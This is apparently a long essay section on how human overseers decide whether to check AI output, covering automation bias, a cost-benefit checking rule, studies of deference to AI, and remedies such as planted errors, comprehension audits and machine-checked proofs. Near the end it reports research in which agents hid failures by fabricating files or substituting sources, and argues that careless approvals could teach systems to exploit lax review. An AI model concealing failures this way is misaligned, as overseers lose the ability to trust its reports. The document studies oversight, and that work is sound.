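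Experts may also stay confident because they see no sign that they are getting worse. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out. The patient goes home with a clear result, and if cancer develops, it may be diagnosed years later at another hospital. In 2024, Macnamara and colleagues argued that AI assistance can also prevent people from recognising their own loss of skill. Rogelberg (2025) reports that the Polish results surprised Romańczyk, who works at one of the four centres. That surprise is weak evidence, but it is consistent with a decline that the doctors had not noticed.

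A future trial could test this with little extra work by asking doctors to predict their own detection rates without AI, before and after a few months of using it. Suppose a doctor's unaided rate falls from 28 to 22 percent. A doctor who still predicts 28 percent is overconfident and has no obvious reason to search harder, while one who predicts 22 percent is aware of the decline. Helplessness would be a plausible explanation only if the doctor predicted a much lower rate than they could achieve and searched less because of it.

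## How people decide whether to check

A doctor who searches less because they expect to find little is acting on a belief about their own ability. In the early 1990s, researchers studied similar decisions by people who could either run a machine by hand or leave it on automatic.

### Trust and self-confidence

In experiments reported in 1992 and 1994, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice. The operators could switch between manual and automatic control whenever they liked. Sometimes a fault made the plant harder to control. People generally used the automation when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own control, and took over when the reverse was true. Trust fell after a fault and took time to recover.

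Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation*, turned these findings into a formal model, in which

preference for automation = trust − self-confidence

An operator using the automation takes over only when this preference falls below a negative threshold, and an operator already in control hands the plant back only when it rises above a positive one. Suppose the thresholds are ±0.27, a value Gao and Lee used, and an operator's trust is 0.6 and their self-confidence 0.8. The preference is −0.2, which is between the two thresholds, so the operator will keep using the automation if it is already running the plant and will stay in manual control if it is not. Two people with the same trust and self-confidence can therefore behave in opposite ways, depending on what they were doing before.

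An operator's trust and self-confidence gradually adjust to their beliefs about the automation's ability and their own. These beliefs become more accurate when the operator can observe the relevant performance, and drift back to their starting point when they can't. Operators can observe their own control of the plant only while they are controlling it, so in the simulations a low initial opinion of their own ability had a large effect on how much they relied on the automation. A low initial opinion of the automation had little effect, because every trial began on automatic and the operators soon saw how well it worked.

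Gao and Lee compared the model with an experiment by See in which 24 people ran a similar plant. The model accounted for 74 to 79 percent of the variation in how much people used the automation. Gao and Lee chose some of the model's settings by searching for values that fitted the same data, which makes this result less impressive. In See's data, operators also became much more confident when they took over during faults in the automation, as Bandura's idea of mastery experiences would predict.

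Gao and Lee distinguish self-confidence, which changes from moment to moment, from self-efficacy, which they treat as a lasting personality trait. But an operator's confidence that they can control the plant by hand is self-efficacy in Bandura's sense.

### A rule for checking

Lee and Moray's operators chose who would do the work. An overseer has usually handed the work over already and has to decide whether to check it. As an illustration, suppose they check when

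p × d × L > c

Here p is the overseer's estimate of the probability that the output contains an error, and d is their estimate of the chance that they would spot the error if they checked. L is the loss they would avoid by catching it, and c is the cost of checking. Trust in the AI lowers p. Self-efficacy raises d, but the relevant confidence is in checking the work rather than doing it. The rule assumes that the overseer raises no false alarms.

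Suppose a missed error wastes 200 minutes and a check takes 5. If 5 percent of outputs contain an error and a check catches an error with probability d, checking saves 0.05 × 200 × d, or 10d minutes on average. This is more than the 5 minutes spent checking only if d exceeds 0.5. The table shows how this changes with the error rate.

| Believed error rate | Checking pays if d exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 |
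| 5% | 0.50 |
| 3% | 0.83 |
| 2% | Never pays |

At a 2 percent error rate, even someone certain to spot the error would spend 5 minutes checking to save an average of only 4. Self-efficacy matters most at moderate error rates, because even people with little confidence have a reason to check when errors are common, and nobody does when errors are rare enough. As an AI improves, the least confident people are likely to stop checking first.

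The rule also shows how helplessness could stop a confident reviewer from checking. Suppose managers ignore half of the reviewer's objections. Catching an error then saves half as much on average, so at a 5 percent error rate the reviewer would need to be certain of spotting errors just to break even. If managers ignore every objection, checking is never worthwhile. This is the universal helplessness that Abramson and colleagues described. A reviewer in this position may be right to stop.

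Whether people check also depends on who bears the loss. Suppose a check takes five minutes, the error rate is 5 percent, and a missed error takes up 200 minutes of the company's time but only 20 of the reviewer's. Even a reviewer who catches every error would save themselves an average of only one minute per check, so a reviewer who considers only their own time will not check.

### How a mistaken belief survives

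Suppose a programmer would spot 80 percent of errors but believes the figure is 40 percent. If 5 percent of outputs contain an error and catching one saves 200 minutes, they expect a five-minute check to save 4 minutes on average, so they skip it. The check would actually save 8 minutes on average, which is 3 more than it takes, so they lose about 300 minutes over 100 outputs. Because they never check, they never see evidence that they underestimated their ability to spot errors.

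Now suppose another programmer makes the opposite mistake. They would spot 40 percent of errors but believe they would spot 80 percent, so they check everything. About five of every 100 outputs contain errors, and the programmer misses about three of those. If the missed errors cause trouble later, the programmer may learn that they are worse at checking than they thought. Experience can therefore correct overconfidence more easily than underconfidence.

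An unlucky start can make a capable reviewer stop checking. Suppose that reviewers give up if they miss the first two errors. Someone who spots 60 percent of errors has a 16 percent chance of missing both (0.4 × 0.4). Someone who spots only 40 percent has the same chance of catching both, but will probably keep checking and learn that they miss more errors than their start suggested.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this kind of bias the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. People repeat what has worked and avoid what has not, so they rarely discover that something they avoid is better than it first seemed. Denrell and March found that the bias is weaker when people learn slowly or remember their experiences less reliably, because they don't abandon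 an option after one bad result. But they also persist longer with options that are bad.

People don't have to stop checking completely for this to happen. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who merely choose an option less often when they think it inferior. A reviewer who goes from checking every output to checking one in ten still gets evidence about their ability, but ten times more slowly.

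Someone who wrongly believes they are bad at checking may become bad at it by not checking. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models a person who accepts or rejects a series of opportunities. Each acceptance gives them more precise information for the next decision, while a rejection returns that precision to a baseline. Similarly, a programmer who doesn't check several changes may lose track of the program, so their next check takes longer and catches fewer errors.

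When an error comes to light without a check, the programmer learns that the AI makes mistakes, which raises p, but not whether they would have spotted the error by checking. They can therefore lose trust in the AI and still not check.

This trap resembles learned helplessness because the person doesn't try and so doesn't discover that trying would work. But it doesn't require a long period without control, or any unpleasant experience beyond a couple of failures. So far, the support for it in oversight is only theoretical. To show that it happens, researchers would need to follow reviewers over time and measure both their ability and their beliefs about that ability.

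### What people say about their own checking

The largest study to relate confidence to checking, *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically during 59 percent of them. For each task, they also rated, from 1 to 5, their confidence in the AI, in their ability to do the task without it, and in their ability to evaluate its output.

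Each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of thinking critically. The odds were about 30 percent higher for each extra point of confidence in doing the task, and about 36 percent higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output. Someone with a 50 percent chance of thinking critically would have about a 33 percent chance with one more point of confidence in the AI, or about a 58 percent chance with one more point of confidence in evaluating its output. The directions of these effects match Lee and Moray's findings and the checking rule, and people's trust in the AI apparently mattered more than confidence in their own abilities.

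But all of this is self-reported, including whether people thought critically. People also counted setting goals and improving their prompts as "critical thinking", so the term covered more than checking. And the survey can't show what causes what. People may check an AI's work because they distrust it, or they may lose confidence in it because they checked carefully and found mistakes. Either would produce the same association.

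Most of the reasons people gave for not thinking critically correspond to a term in the rule. Eighty-three people mentioned trusting or relying on the AI (a low p), 55 said the task was trivial (a low L), and 44 said they lacked time (a high c). Another 58 described obstacles to inspecting the answer, such as not knowing the subject (a low d). Some who relied on the AI also doubted they could write a legal letter or check grammar without it, so they accepted its answers by default.

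Seventy-two people found something wrong with an answer but had trouble improving it, which is closer to helplessness. One asked for a different solution to a programming error, but the AI kept recommending the same wrong one. Another was criticized by colleagues for a document ChatGPT had helped write, and didn't know how to improve it. A few such experiences might teach someone that checking is pointless, although the survey did not follow respondents to find out.

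Another survey suggests that people who agree about the risk can still differ in how often they check. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who build software mainly by describing what they want and running the result, a practice known as vibe coding. The sample had equal numbers of professional developers, novices and people with no programming background. All three groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI-written code, but about 45 percent of the professionals said they always checked it before use. The only people who said they never checked it were non-developers.

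The groups seem to have had similar values of p in the rule but different values of d. That would make self-efficacy important, but the professionals also used vibe coding more often for work, where mistakes may have worse consequences. People who consider checking part of their profession may also exaggerate how often they do it.

### Following an AI that is wrong

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant based on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with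 a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, people with the assistant consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93 percent of its correct answers and 80 percent of its wrong ones. People without it solved 46 percent of the puzzles, while those with it solved 71 percent when it was set to be right and 32 percent when it was set to be wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

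The 80 percent figure probably overstates how many people gave up thinking. The assistant's wrong answers were the ones people tend to reach on their own, and people without the assistant got more than half of the puzzles wrong. Someone would count as having surrendered even if they worked through a puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the assistant agree. Still, the drop in accuracy from 46 to 32 percent shows that the wrong advice misled some people who would otherwise have been right.

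The assistant was wrong about half the time, but people who had it solved about 51 percent of the puzzles on average, slightly more than those without it, so using it was not obviously foolish either. But their confidence in their answers rose about twice as much as their accuracy, to 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for people without the assistant. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a better system can be rational. Like Marcoccia and colleagues, they measured confidence in answers rather than self-efficacy, so their experiments can't show whether people deferred because they doubted themselves.

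The third experiment is the most useful for the checking rule. Some participants received immediate feedback on their answers, and earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct one. They rejected 42 percent of the wrong advice they consulted, compared with 20 percent in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the correct advice, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. The reward raised L, and the feedback raised p by showing them that the assistant made mistakes. Since everyone in this group got both, the experiment can't separate their effects.

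People who believed their effort was useless would presumably not have responded this way. Rewards and feedback helped, but many participants still followed bad advice on puzzles they might have solved alone. Even with these incentives, they solved only 46 percent of the puzzles when the assistant was set to be wrong, compared with 64 percent on a puzzle without an assistant.

Time pressure had a less clear effect. In the second experiment, people followed wrong advice about as often with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle (72 percent) as without one (75 percent), even though the limit should have made checking harder. The limit mainly made them worse at the puzzles.

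### Choosing to check an agent less

The October 2026 study by Dissanayake and colleagues began with interviews in which 12 regular AI users talked about accepting work without examining it carefully. Several described this as a choice. They checked important work more closely and let other work through when they were in a hurry or had little interest in it. One stopped examining an AI's work once it seemed to be doing a good job. Another knew they should check more and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. But some realised only afterwards that they had stopped paying attention. One of these started verifying things again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

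These accounts are self-reported, and people may describe a lapse as a decision because it sounds better. The laboratory part of the study doesn't establish which it was, because participants knew researchers were recording them and may have checked more than usual. One participant still said the tasks felt too low-stakes to need much effort.

The laboratory results hint that people's estimate of the risk can change quickly. In some tasks the agent's code visibly failed the compulsory checks. When a task with a hidden error came next, participants fixed the error in 12 of 24 attempts. When they completed one task with correct code in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. It is as if the failure raised p and a single success lowered it again. However, the 11 attempts came from only six people, and overall participants fixed hidden errors about as often before a visible failure as after one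 (39 and 40 percent).

People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had fixed the hidden error than their confidence was. Their confidence was similar either way, but they rated their thoroughness at 4.1 out of 5 when they fixed the error and 3.5 when they missed it. The difference in thoroughness also appeared when the same person fixed one error and missed another. So people seem to have some idea of how much effort they put into a check, even when they can't tell whether it was good enough. Seeing their results halfway through the session did not significantly lower their confidence.

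### Telling the explanations apart

A reviewer who seldom checks might be helpless, falsely confident, complacent or reasonable. Their confidence and how they respond to an error can show which.

| Explanation | Confidence | Checking | After discovering an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned helplessness | Low, because they expect their efforts to change nothing | Little, even when an error would be costly | Little change, since the error seems to confirm that effort is useless |
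| False confidence | Higher than their ability justifies | Skipped as unnecessary, or done badly and trusted | Surprise, and better checks if they learn that they missed it |
| Complacency | High in the AI, whatever they think of themselves | Declines while the AI keeps succeeding, especially when they are busy | More checking for a while, then a return to the old habit |
| Reasonable reliance | Roughly accurate about both the AI and themselves | More when errors are likely or costly, less when checking is expensive | More checking of similar work for as long as the evidence justifies it |

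Most of the evidence fits the last three rows better than the first. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident with an AI and rejected more bad advice when they had an incentive to, and the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked important work more. The people in Lee, Sarkar and colleagues' survey who could not get an AI to correct its answer are the most likely examples of helplessness, but nobody measured whether they later stopped trying when trying would have worked.

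The rows can also overlap. A reviewer may reasonably stop checking a reliable AI and then fail to notice that it has started to do a different kind of work. Complacency and reasonable reliance look the same until conditions change. An employer could test for helplessness by telling reviewers that an error in the next batch would be unusually serious. Reasonable reviewers should check more, and so should falsely confident ones if they understand that they might miss something, while helpless reviewers should hardly respond.

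### When less checking is sensible

Checking everything would waste much of the time an AI saves. It makes sense to check less when errors are rare, when they are easy to reverse, or when an automatic test would catch them. Someone who really is bad at spotting a certain kind of error may also be right to leave that checking to a colleague. In all these cases, infrequent checking is not evidence of a problem with the reviewer.

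An average loss can be misleading, however. Suppose 99 out of 100 errors lose 200 minutes each, but the other deletes customer records and loses 100,000. The average loss is then about 1,200 minutes instead of 200. At a 2 percent error rate, a five-minute check was never worthwhile before, but now it is for anyone with more than about a 21 percent chance of spotting an error. A reviewer who has seen only ordinary errors would probably underestimate L and stop checking too soon.

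The rule also leaves out what people learn from a check. Suppose a programmer believes that 2 percent of outputs contain an error that would waste 200 minutes if missed, and would spot 80 percent of those errors when checking. Checking one output in 20 would mean 50 checks per 1,000 outputs, which would take 250 minutes and save about 160, a net loss of 90 minutes. But if the true error rate had risen to 10 percent, the programmer would find about four errors in those 50 checks instead of about one. The programmer could then start checking everything, which would save a net 11,000 minutes over the next 1,000 outputs. Even a 1 percent chance of such a rise would make the occasional checks worthwhile.

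## Whether hands-on work restores oversight

Occasional checks can show a programmer that an AI has started to make more mistakes. Working by hand is supposed to go further and restore the knowledge or confidence that passive use took away. The closest test of this is a 1996 experiment with engine gauges, which probably restored participants' attention rather than their knowledge or confidence.

### Ten minutes of manual control

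Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while a program monitored the engine gauges. As in the earlier complacency experiments, the program missed some faults and people had to catch them. Everyone completed three 30-minute sessions. In one group, everyone took over the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned them to the program. In another, only those who had been monitoring badly took over. The comparison groups left the gauges to the program throughout.

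For the first 40 minutes, all the groups caught few of the faults that the program missed. The two groups that had a period of manual work caught significantly more afterward, even though the program was doing the work again. The result is more convincing for the group in which everyone took over. In the other, people were selected because they had scored badly, and such people tend to do better next time anyway.

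These people are unlikely to have lost a skill in 40 minutes and regained it in ten, especially one as simple as noticing a pointer in the wrong place. Their confidence may have risen, since each fault they caught by hand was a small success, but success at such an easy task counts for little in Bandura's theory. A change in attention seems more likely, but the manual period changed several things at once. With the program off, every fault reached them, so they may have come to expect more faults. They also had a break from monotony.

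A follow-up experiment could separate these explanations. One group would work by hand for ten minutes, a second would spend that time with a program that missed as many faults as the first group encountered, and a third would do an unrelated task. If the second group later did as well as the first, the benefit would come from seeing faults, and an employer could get the same benefit by planting errors.

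Practice at a task may also do little to improve how people supervise it. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues that alternated manual work with automation, people improved steadily in the manual periods but not consistently in the automated ones. The researchers concluded that simple practice might not be enough.

Adaptive automation moves tasks between person and machine as conditions change. In *Teaming with Technology*, Johnson combined studies from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduces workload and moderately improves performance and safety. This finding supports manual practice only indirectly, because adaptive automation also takes work away from people when they are busy.

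### Practice on the machine's mistakes

People can also learn by seeing a machine fail. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some of them saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could make them. Those who saw the mistakes later checked more of the information needed to verify a diagnosis, though still not all of it. People who accepted a wrong diagnosis tended to have checked the least.

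Experience therefore worked better than a warning, which weakens the case for rules that rely on making overseers aware of automation bias. But *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, also reports a companion experiment with another 24 people, some of whom found out during training that the alarm could miss a fault. They became better at watching for faults the alarm had missed, but they did not check its diagnoses more or follow fewer wrong ones. With so few people, the experiment could have failed to detect a small improvement. Still, a programmer who has seen an agent delete the wrong file may become more careful about its deletions without checking its calculations any more closely.

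Most of the bugs planted in the AI-written code that students practised on were tiny, such as a counter that went up by two instead of one, or a loop that started one position too far along. Pădurean and colleagues report that when the first bug a student met was a planted one, the next attempt succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent when the AI had misunderstood the request. Students who edited the code typically changed 4 characters to deal with a planted bug and 24 to deal with a misunderstanding.

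The difference arises partly because the software planted bugs only in code that was already correct, but it still shows what the students were practising. A capable agent is probably more likely to solve the wrong problem than to miscount a loop, and the students found misunderstandings much harder to repair. If what they learned is as narrow as in the process plant, many hours of fixing loops may not help them notice that a program ignores refunds.

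The students also did not find out what they had overlooked, because they saw a failed test whenever something was wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants learned what they had missed, and the share of hidden errors they fixed nearly doubled. This is the best evidence so far that exposure to an AI's mistakes makes people better at checking code, though it comes from a single session without a comparison group.

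### Tools that make people think first

Some tools try to make people think before they see or accept an AI's answer. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only if they asked.

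People using these designs followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation, but they still followed too many. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this overreliance the most. A company that chooses tools by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to drop the most effective ones. The designs also helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't, though the second group may need the help most.

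*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial run in August 2026 that left the AI's help unrestricted and instead told people how they were using it. (This Maier did not work on the dog experiments.) The 704 participants practised ten fraction problems with an assistant that gave hints by default and a full answer only on request. They then took a six-problem test without AI.

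After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message about how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice, and what to notice about their understanding. Others earned points for effort: 10 for a correct answer with no help or only hints, 5 if they had asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they had asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value.

| Group | Practice problems on which people asked for the full answer | Test problems solved |
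|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 64% |

Across the four AI groups, people with feedback solved about 66 percent of the test problems and people without it about 60 percent, a difference of roughly one extra problem for every three people. Feedback also cut the odds of asking for a full answer by about half. Both effects were statistically significant in the one-sided tests that Maier and colleagues had planned in advance, but neither would have been significant in the more usual two-sided test, so another trial could easily find no effect.

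Feedback seems to have worked mainly by interrupting the habit of asking for full answers. After asking for one full answer, people without feedback asked for the next one too 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people with feedback. The points reduced overall use of the assistant, but did not significantly reduce requests for full answers or improve test scores.

People who were more confident that they could do the task without AI asked for far fewer answers and did better on the test. This fits the claim about self-efficacy, but these people may have been more confident because they were already better at fractions. Feedback did not make people noticeably better at predicting their own scores.

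Access to the AI without feedback or points did not significantly lower people's test scores, unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Maier and colleagues point out that fewer than 40 percent of these participants ever asked for a full answer, while 61 percent of Liu and colleagues' participants said they had used the AI mainly to get answers. Maier and colleagues' participants also knew that they would be tested without AI. Like the guided tutor for school students, the feedback at best brought people back to about the level of those who had practised alone. It also couldn't teach them to catch an AI's errors, because the researchers had designed the assistant to give correct answers.

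### Practice built into the job

Airlines have the longest experience of asking professionals to practise what a machine normally does. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration found an increase in manual handling errors and advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow. This requires no extra flights, but it may not train the right skill. The pilots Casner and colleagues studied could still hold an altitude by hand, but had more trouble working out where they were and what to do next. A pilot who flies by hand while the computer navigates gets no practice at that. Similarly, a programmer who types out an agent's design gets no practice at designing.

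People may also practice the wrong tasks if employers let them choose. *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, ed., 1993), a US Navy report, contains guidelines based on the assumption that pilots prefer to do the easier or more rewarding tasks themselves. Programmers who set aside a morning to work without AI may similarly pick the tasks they enjoy and already do well.

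Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI, partly so that an organisation keeps someone who understands the work well enough to oversee it. But the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate in those procedures fell. If the fall was real, frequent unaided work did not prevent it, possibly because the doctors got little feedback on what they overlooked. Unaided practice would probably work better on cases where someone knows the answer and can tell the doctor what they missed.

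The cost of unaided work is easy to estimate. If AI makes a programmer s times as productive and the programmer works without it for a fraction f of the time, then

share of output lost = f × (1 − 1/s)

If an AI triples output, working without it one day in ten reduces output by about 7 percent. If the AI multiplies output by ten, the loss rises to 9 percent. The loss can't exceed 10 percent, however good the AI becomes. A company may still decide that this is too much, especially if its competitors don't set aside days to work without AI.

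### Planted errors at work

During airport screeners' ordinary work, a system called threat image projection inserts pictures of guns, knives and bombs into X-ray images of real bags. After a screener responds or fails to respond, the system reveals that the threat was not real. This measures how often each screener catches threats, gives screeners practice and makes threats seem less rare.

Errors planted in AI output, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, would work the same way. An employer who saw a reviewer miss several could give that person a break, other work or more training. Because the employer knows where the errors are, reviewers don't have to notice that their own attention has slipped.

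Whether planted errors help a reviewer catch real ones depends on how the reviewer responds to them. Take the imaginary reviewer from the discussion of attention, who checks 1,000 outputs containing one error and has a 23 percent chance of missing it. Planting nine more errors raises the rate to 10 in 1,000. If the reviewer starts flagging outputs on weaker evidence, as suits this higher rate, their chance of missing the real error falls to 7 percent, but they also raise about 55 more false alarms. This is worthwhile only if missing an error is at least 340 times as bad as raising a false alarm, which is clearly true for a bomb but may not be for an ordinary bug.

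Measuring one person's performance with seeded errors also takes a long time. Reviewing 1,000 outputs at two minutes each takes most of a working week, and after four weeks the reviewer would have encountered 36 planted errors. Someone who catches 80 percent of errors on average could easily score from 67 to 93 percent by luck, so an employer should be slow to judge individuals and would learn more from a whole team's results.

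The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. Someone must also reliably remove them before the work reaches customers. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the scores to decide on pay, reviewers have a reason to look for planted errors and neglect the rest of the job.

### Explaining the work to an auditor

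An employer can also ask people to explain the work they approved. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes this for companies that use AI to develop AI. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, study it, and then question those responsible, at short notice and for up to about 90 minutes. The people being questioned could use an AI to find and display material but not to answer the questions.

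The auditors would expect the team to thoroughly understand the design, what the code does and the decisions made along the way, and to know the results well. Nobody would have to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because the field doesn't know. At least one team member must be able to answer questions about each important aspect. The audit assesses what the team understood when it approved the work, so studying just before the audit shouldn't help. If the team fails, the company must pause the release of anything that depends on the work until the team has fixed the gap. The individuals should face no penalty.

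No company has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with at least 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (around 45 per audit) and 150 hours of staff time, not counting the time to bring the auditors into the company. If one in ten pieces of work would fail an audit, 22 random audits have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If one in twenty would fail, it would take 45 audits to have the same chance.

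Related evidence suggests that audits could help. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. In Sankaranarayanan's experiment, novices who had to explain AI-written code before accepting it were about half as likely to fail at maintaining it later. But they explained every substantial piece of code as they worked. A programmer audited once or twice a year might still approve most code without understanding it, unless the possibility of an audit changes their habits.

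An audit might also reveal false confidence. Bodkin and colleagues describe a fictional team that answers the general questions well and then fails a follow-up about the details. In Kardas and O'Brien's juggling experiment, writing an explanation did not by itself correct people's confidence, so the follow-up questions may matter more than the explaining.

### When careless approvals become training data

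In an August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues bring together most of these remedies in six groups: friction that makes people think, better choices about what needs approval, monitoring of the overseers, training, workload, and job design. Some of the remedies are very simple. An agent could present a complete, logical unit of work for approval instead of asking at every step. Software could check whatever doesn't require judgement. Employers could enforce breaks, drop targets that reward volume, and make sure that whoever approves the work doesn't benefit from approving it.

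The paper has no experiments, so it can't show which remedies work best or whether they work together. It argues for combining them because measures such as breaks and audits still work when the overseer's own judgement has weakened.

The most distinctive risk it raises is that bad oversight could make the AI worse. Companies often train AI systems on people's reactions to them, and may treat an approval as a sign of success. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful overseer approves 90 percent of good plans and 20 percent of bad ones, while a tired overseer approves 95 percent and 85 percent. The gap in approval rates that the system can learn from shrinks from 70 percentage points to 10. If the tired overseer also prefers plans that are confident and easy to skim, the system may learn to produce those instead of good plans. Such plans make careful review even less likely.

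Mitchell and colleagues add that an agent might learn which failures people tend to overlook. They cite research in which agents hid failures by fabricating files or substituting sources, but that research doesn't show that careless approvals taught the agents to do this. Developers should also be able to weaken the loop by comparing approvals with an independent measure of quality before training on them, as the paper recommends.

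Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, including that the harm is modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent acts and needs someone to follow its plan as it unfolds. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. Their reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people fail to adapt. Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than new users did, possibly because they had learned when to step in.

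Another objection is that better explanations and records will solve the problem. According to the paper, this is partly right, but explanations can be wrong and can win people's trust without deserving it. A clearer display also doesn't help a reviewer who is exhausted or lacks the expertise to judge what it shows. Pressure in teams can't replace individual attention either, because automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, as Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found.

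The remaining objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with what people want that nobody needs to oversee them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated this, and that the usual training methods rely on human judgements that may be getting worse. Their reply is strong for today's systems but weaker as a prediction, because developers could use evidence other than human judgements to check whether a system behaves well.

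### Work that nobody could build or read

All these remedies assume that a person who practises enough can judge the work, but there may be too much of it to review. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Bodkin and colleagues also studied public AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code a typical regular contributor submitted rose by 183 percent. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level for code with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other code.

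These figures suggest that reviewers had not given up. The amount of code nearly tripled while comments per line fell to 36 to 46 percent of their earlier level, so the total number of comments stayed about the same or rose slightly. This calculation is rough, and comments are an imperfect measure of attention, but reviewers seem to have spread a similar effort over far more code, a problem that confidence and skill would not fix. Ordinary contributors' code without signs of AI use was also as likely as before to get a human review, at about 80 percent, so an employer who tracked only whether reviews took place would have noticed little.

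Hands-on work can't keep up with this volume either. A programmer who approves 20,000 lines a week and writes 200 by hand gets to know 1 percent of the code well. The practice may maintain their general skill, but they won't learn from it what is in the other 99 percent. Sampling helps to find widespread problems, which is the purpose of comprehension audits. It is a poor way to find a single disastrous flaw, because someone who inspects a random 5 percent of the code has only a 5 percent chance of looking at the flaw.

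The other difficulty is that practice can restore a skill the overseer once had, but an AI may do work the overseer could not have done with any amount of practice. This is Bainbridge's "impossible task" again. The task is less hopeless when an answer is much easier to check than to find. It is extremely hard, even for powerful computers, to find the two large prime numbers whose product is a given 600-digit number, but any laptop can multiply them to confirm the answer. A plan for a hospital's computer system can't be checked this way, and people may discover its faults only after years of use.

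### What tests and proofs leave to people

Automated tests run a program on chosen cases and compare the results with the expected ones. They can run after every change, and repetition doesn't make them less reliable. But they cover only the cases that someone included, which is why the code that ignored refunds could pass its compulsory checks. If the same AI writes the code and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both.

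A machine-checked proof can cover every case. The author writes a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and a proof that the program does it. A proof checker such as Lean then confirms that each step follows from the rules of logic. The overseer doesn't need to understand the proof or be able to find it, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote it. This is the strongest answer to the objection that people can't oversee work they couldn't have done.

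Such proofs have an impressive record. In 2011, Yang and colleagues reported that they had tried to break compilers, the programs that translate code into instructions for a computer, and had found hundreds of bugs in ordinary ones. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, they found bugs only in the parts that the proof did not cover. In 2017, Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified systems for coordinating many computers and found 16 bugs, which came from false assumptions, mostly about the places where the verified code met unverified code.

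A proof is only as useful as the specification and assumptions behind it. If a specification requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the result to contain the same items as the original list. If a specification defines a member's balance as the sum of their charges, a proof would certify code that ignores refunds.

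Specifications can also be long. The one for seL4, an operating system core that researchers verified in 2009, had about 4,900 lines for about 8,700 lines of code. Reading it carefully is easier than reading the code and the proof, but it still takes work. Many goals are hard to state precisely, such as making a web page that confused customers can use or writing a summary that doesn't mislead.

As tests and proofs improve, mistakes about what to build should make up a larger share of the remaining errors. Suppose that 80 of 100 errors are coding slips and 20 are mistakes about what to build. If automated checks catch 95 percent of the slips and none of the other mistakes, 24 errors remain, and 20 of them are about what to build. A reviewer who has practised only on slips would be badly prepared to find those 20.

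Writing loops by hand would therefore be less worth keeping than deciding what a program should do, choosing cases that could expose a misunderstanding, and writing down the right answers before seeing the AI's. These three tasks are constructive in Chi and Wylie's ranking because the person has to produce something new, and they take far less time than writing the whole program. They require knowledge of the business or the patients as well as the code, so the best person for them may not be a programmer.

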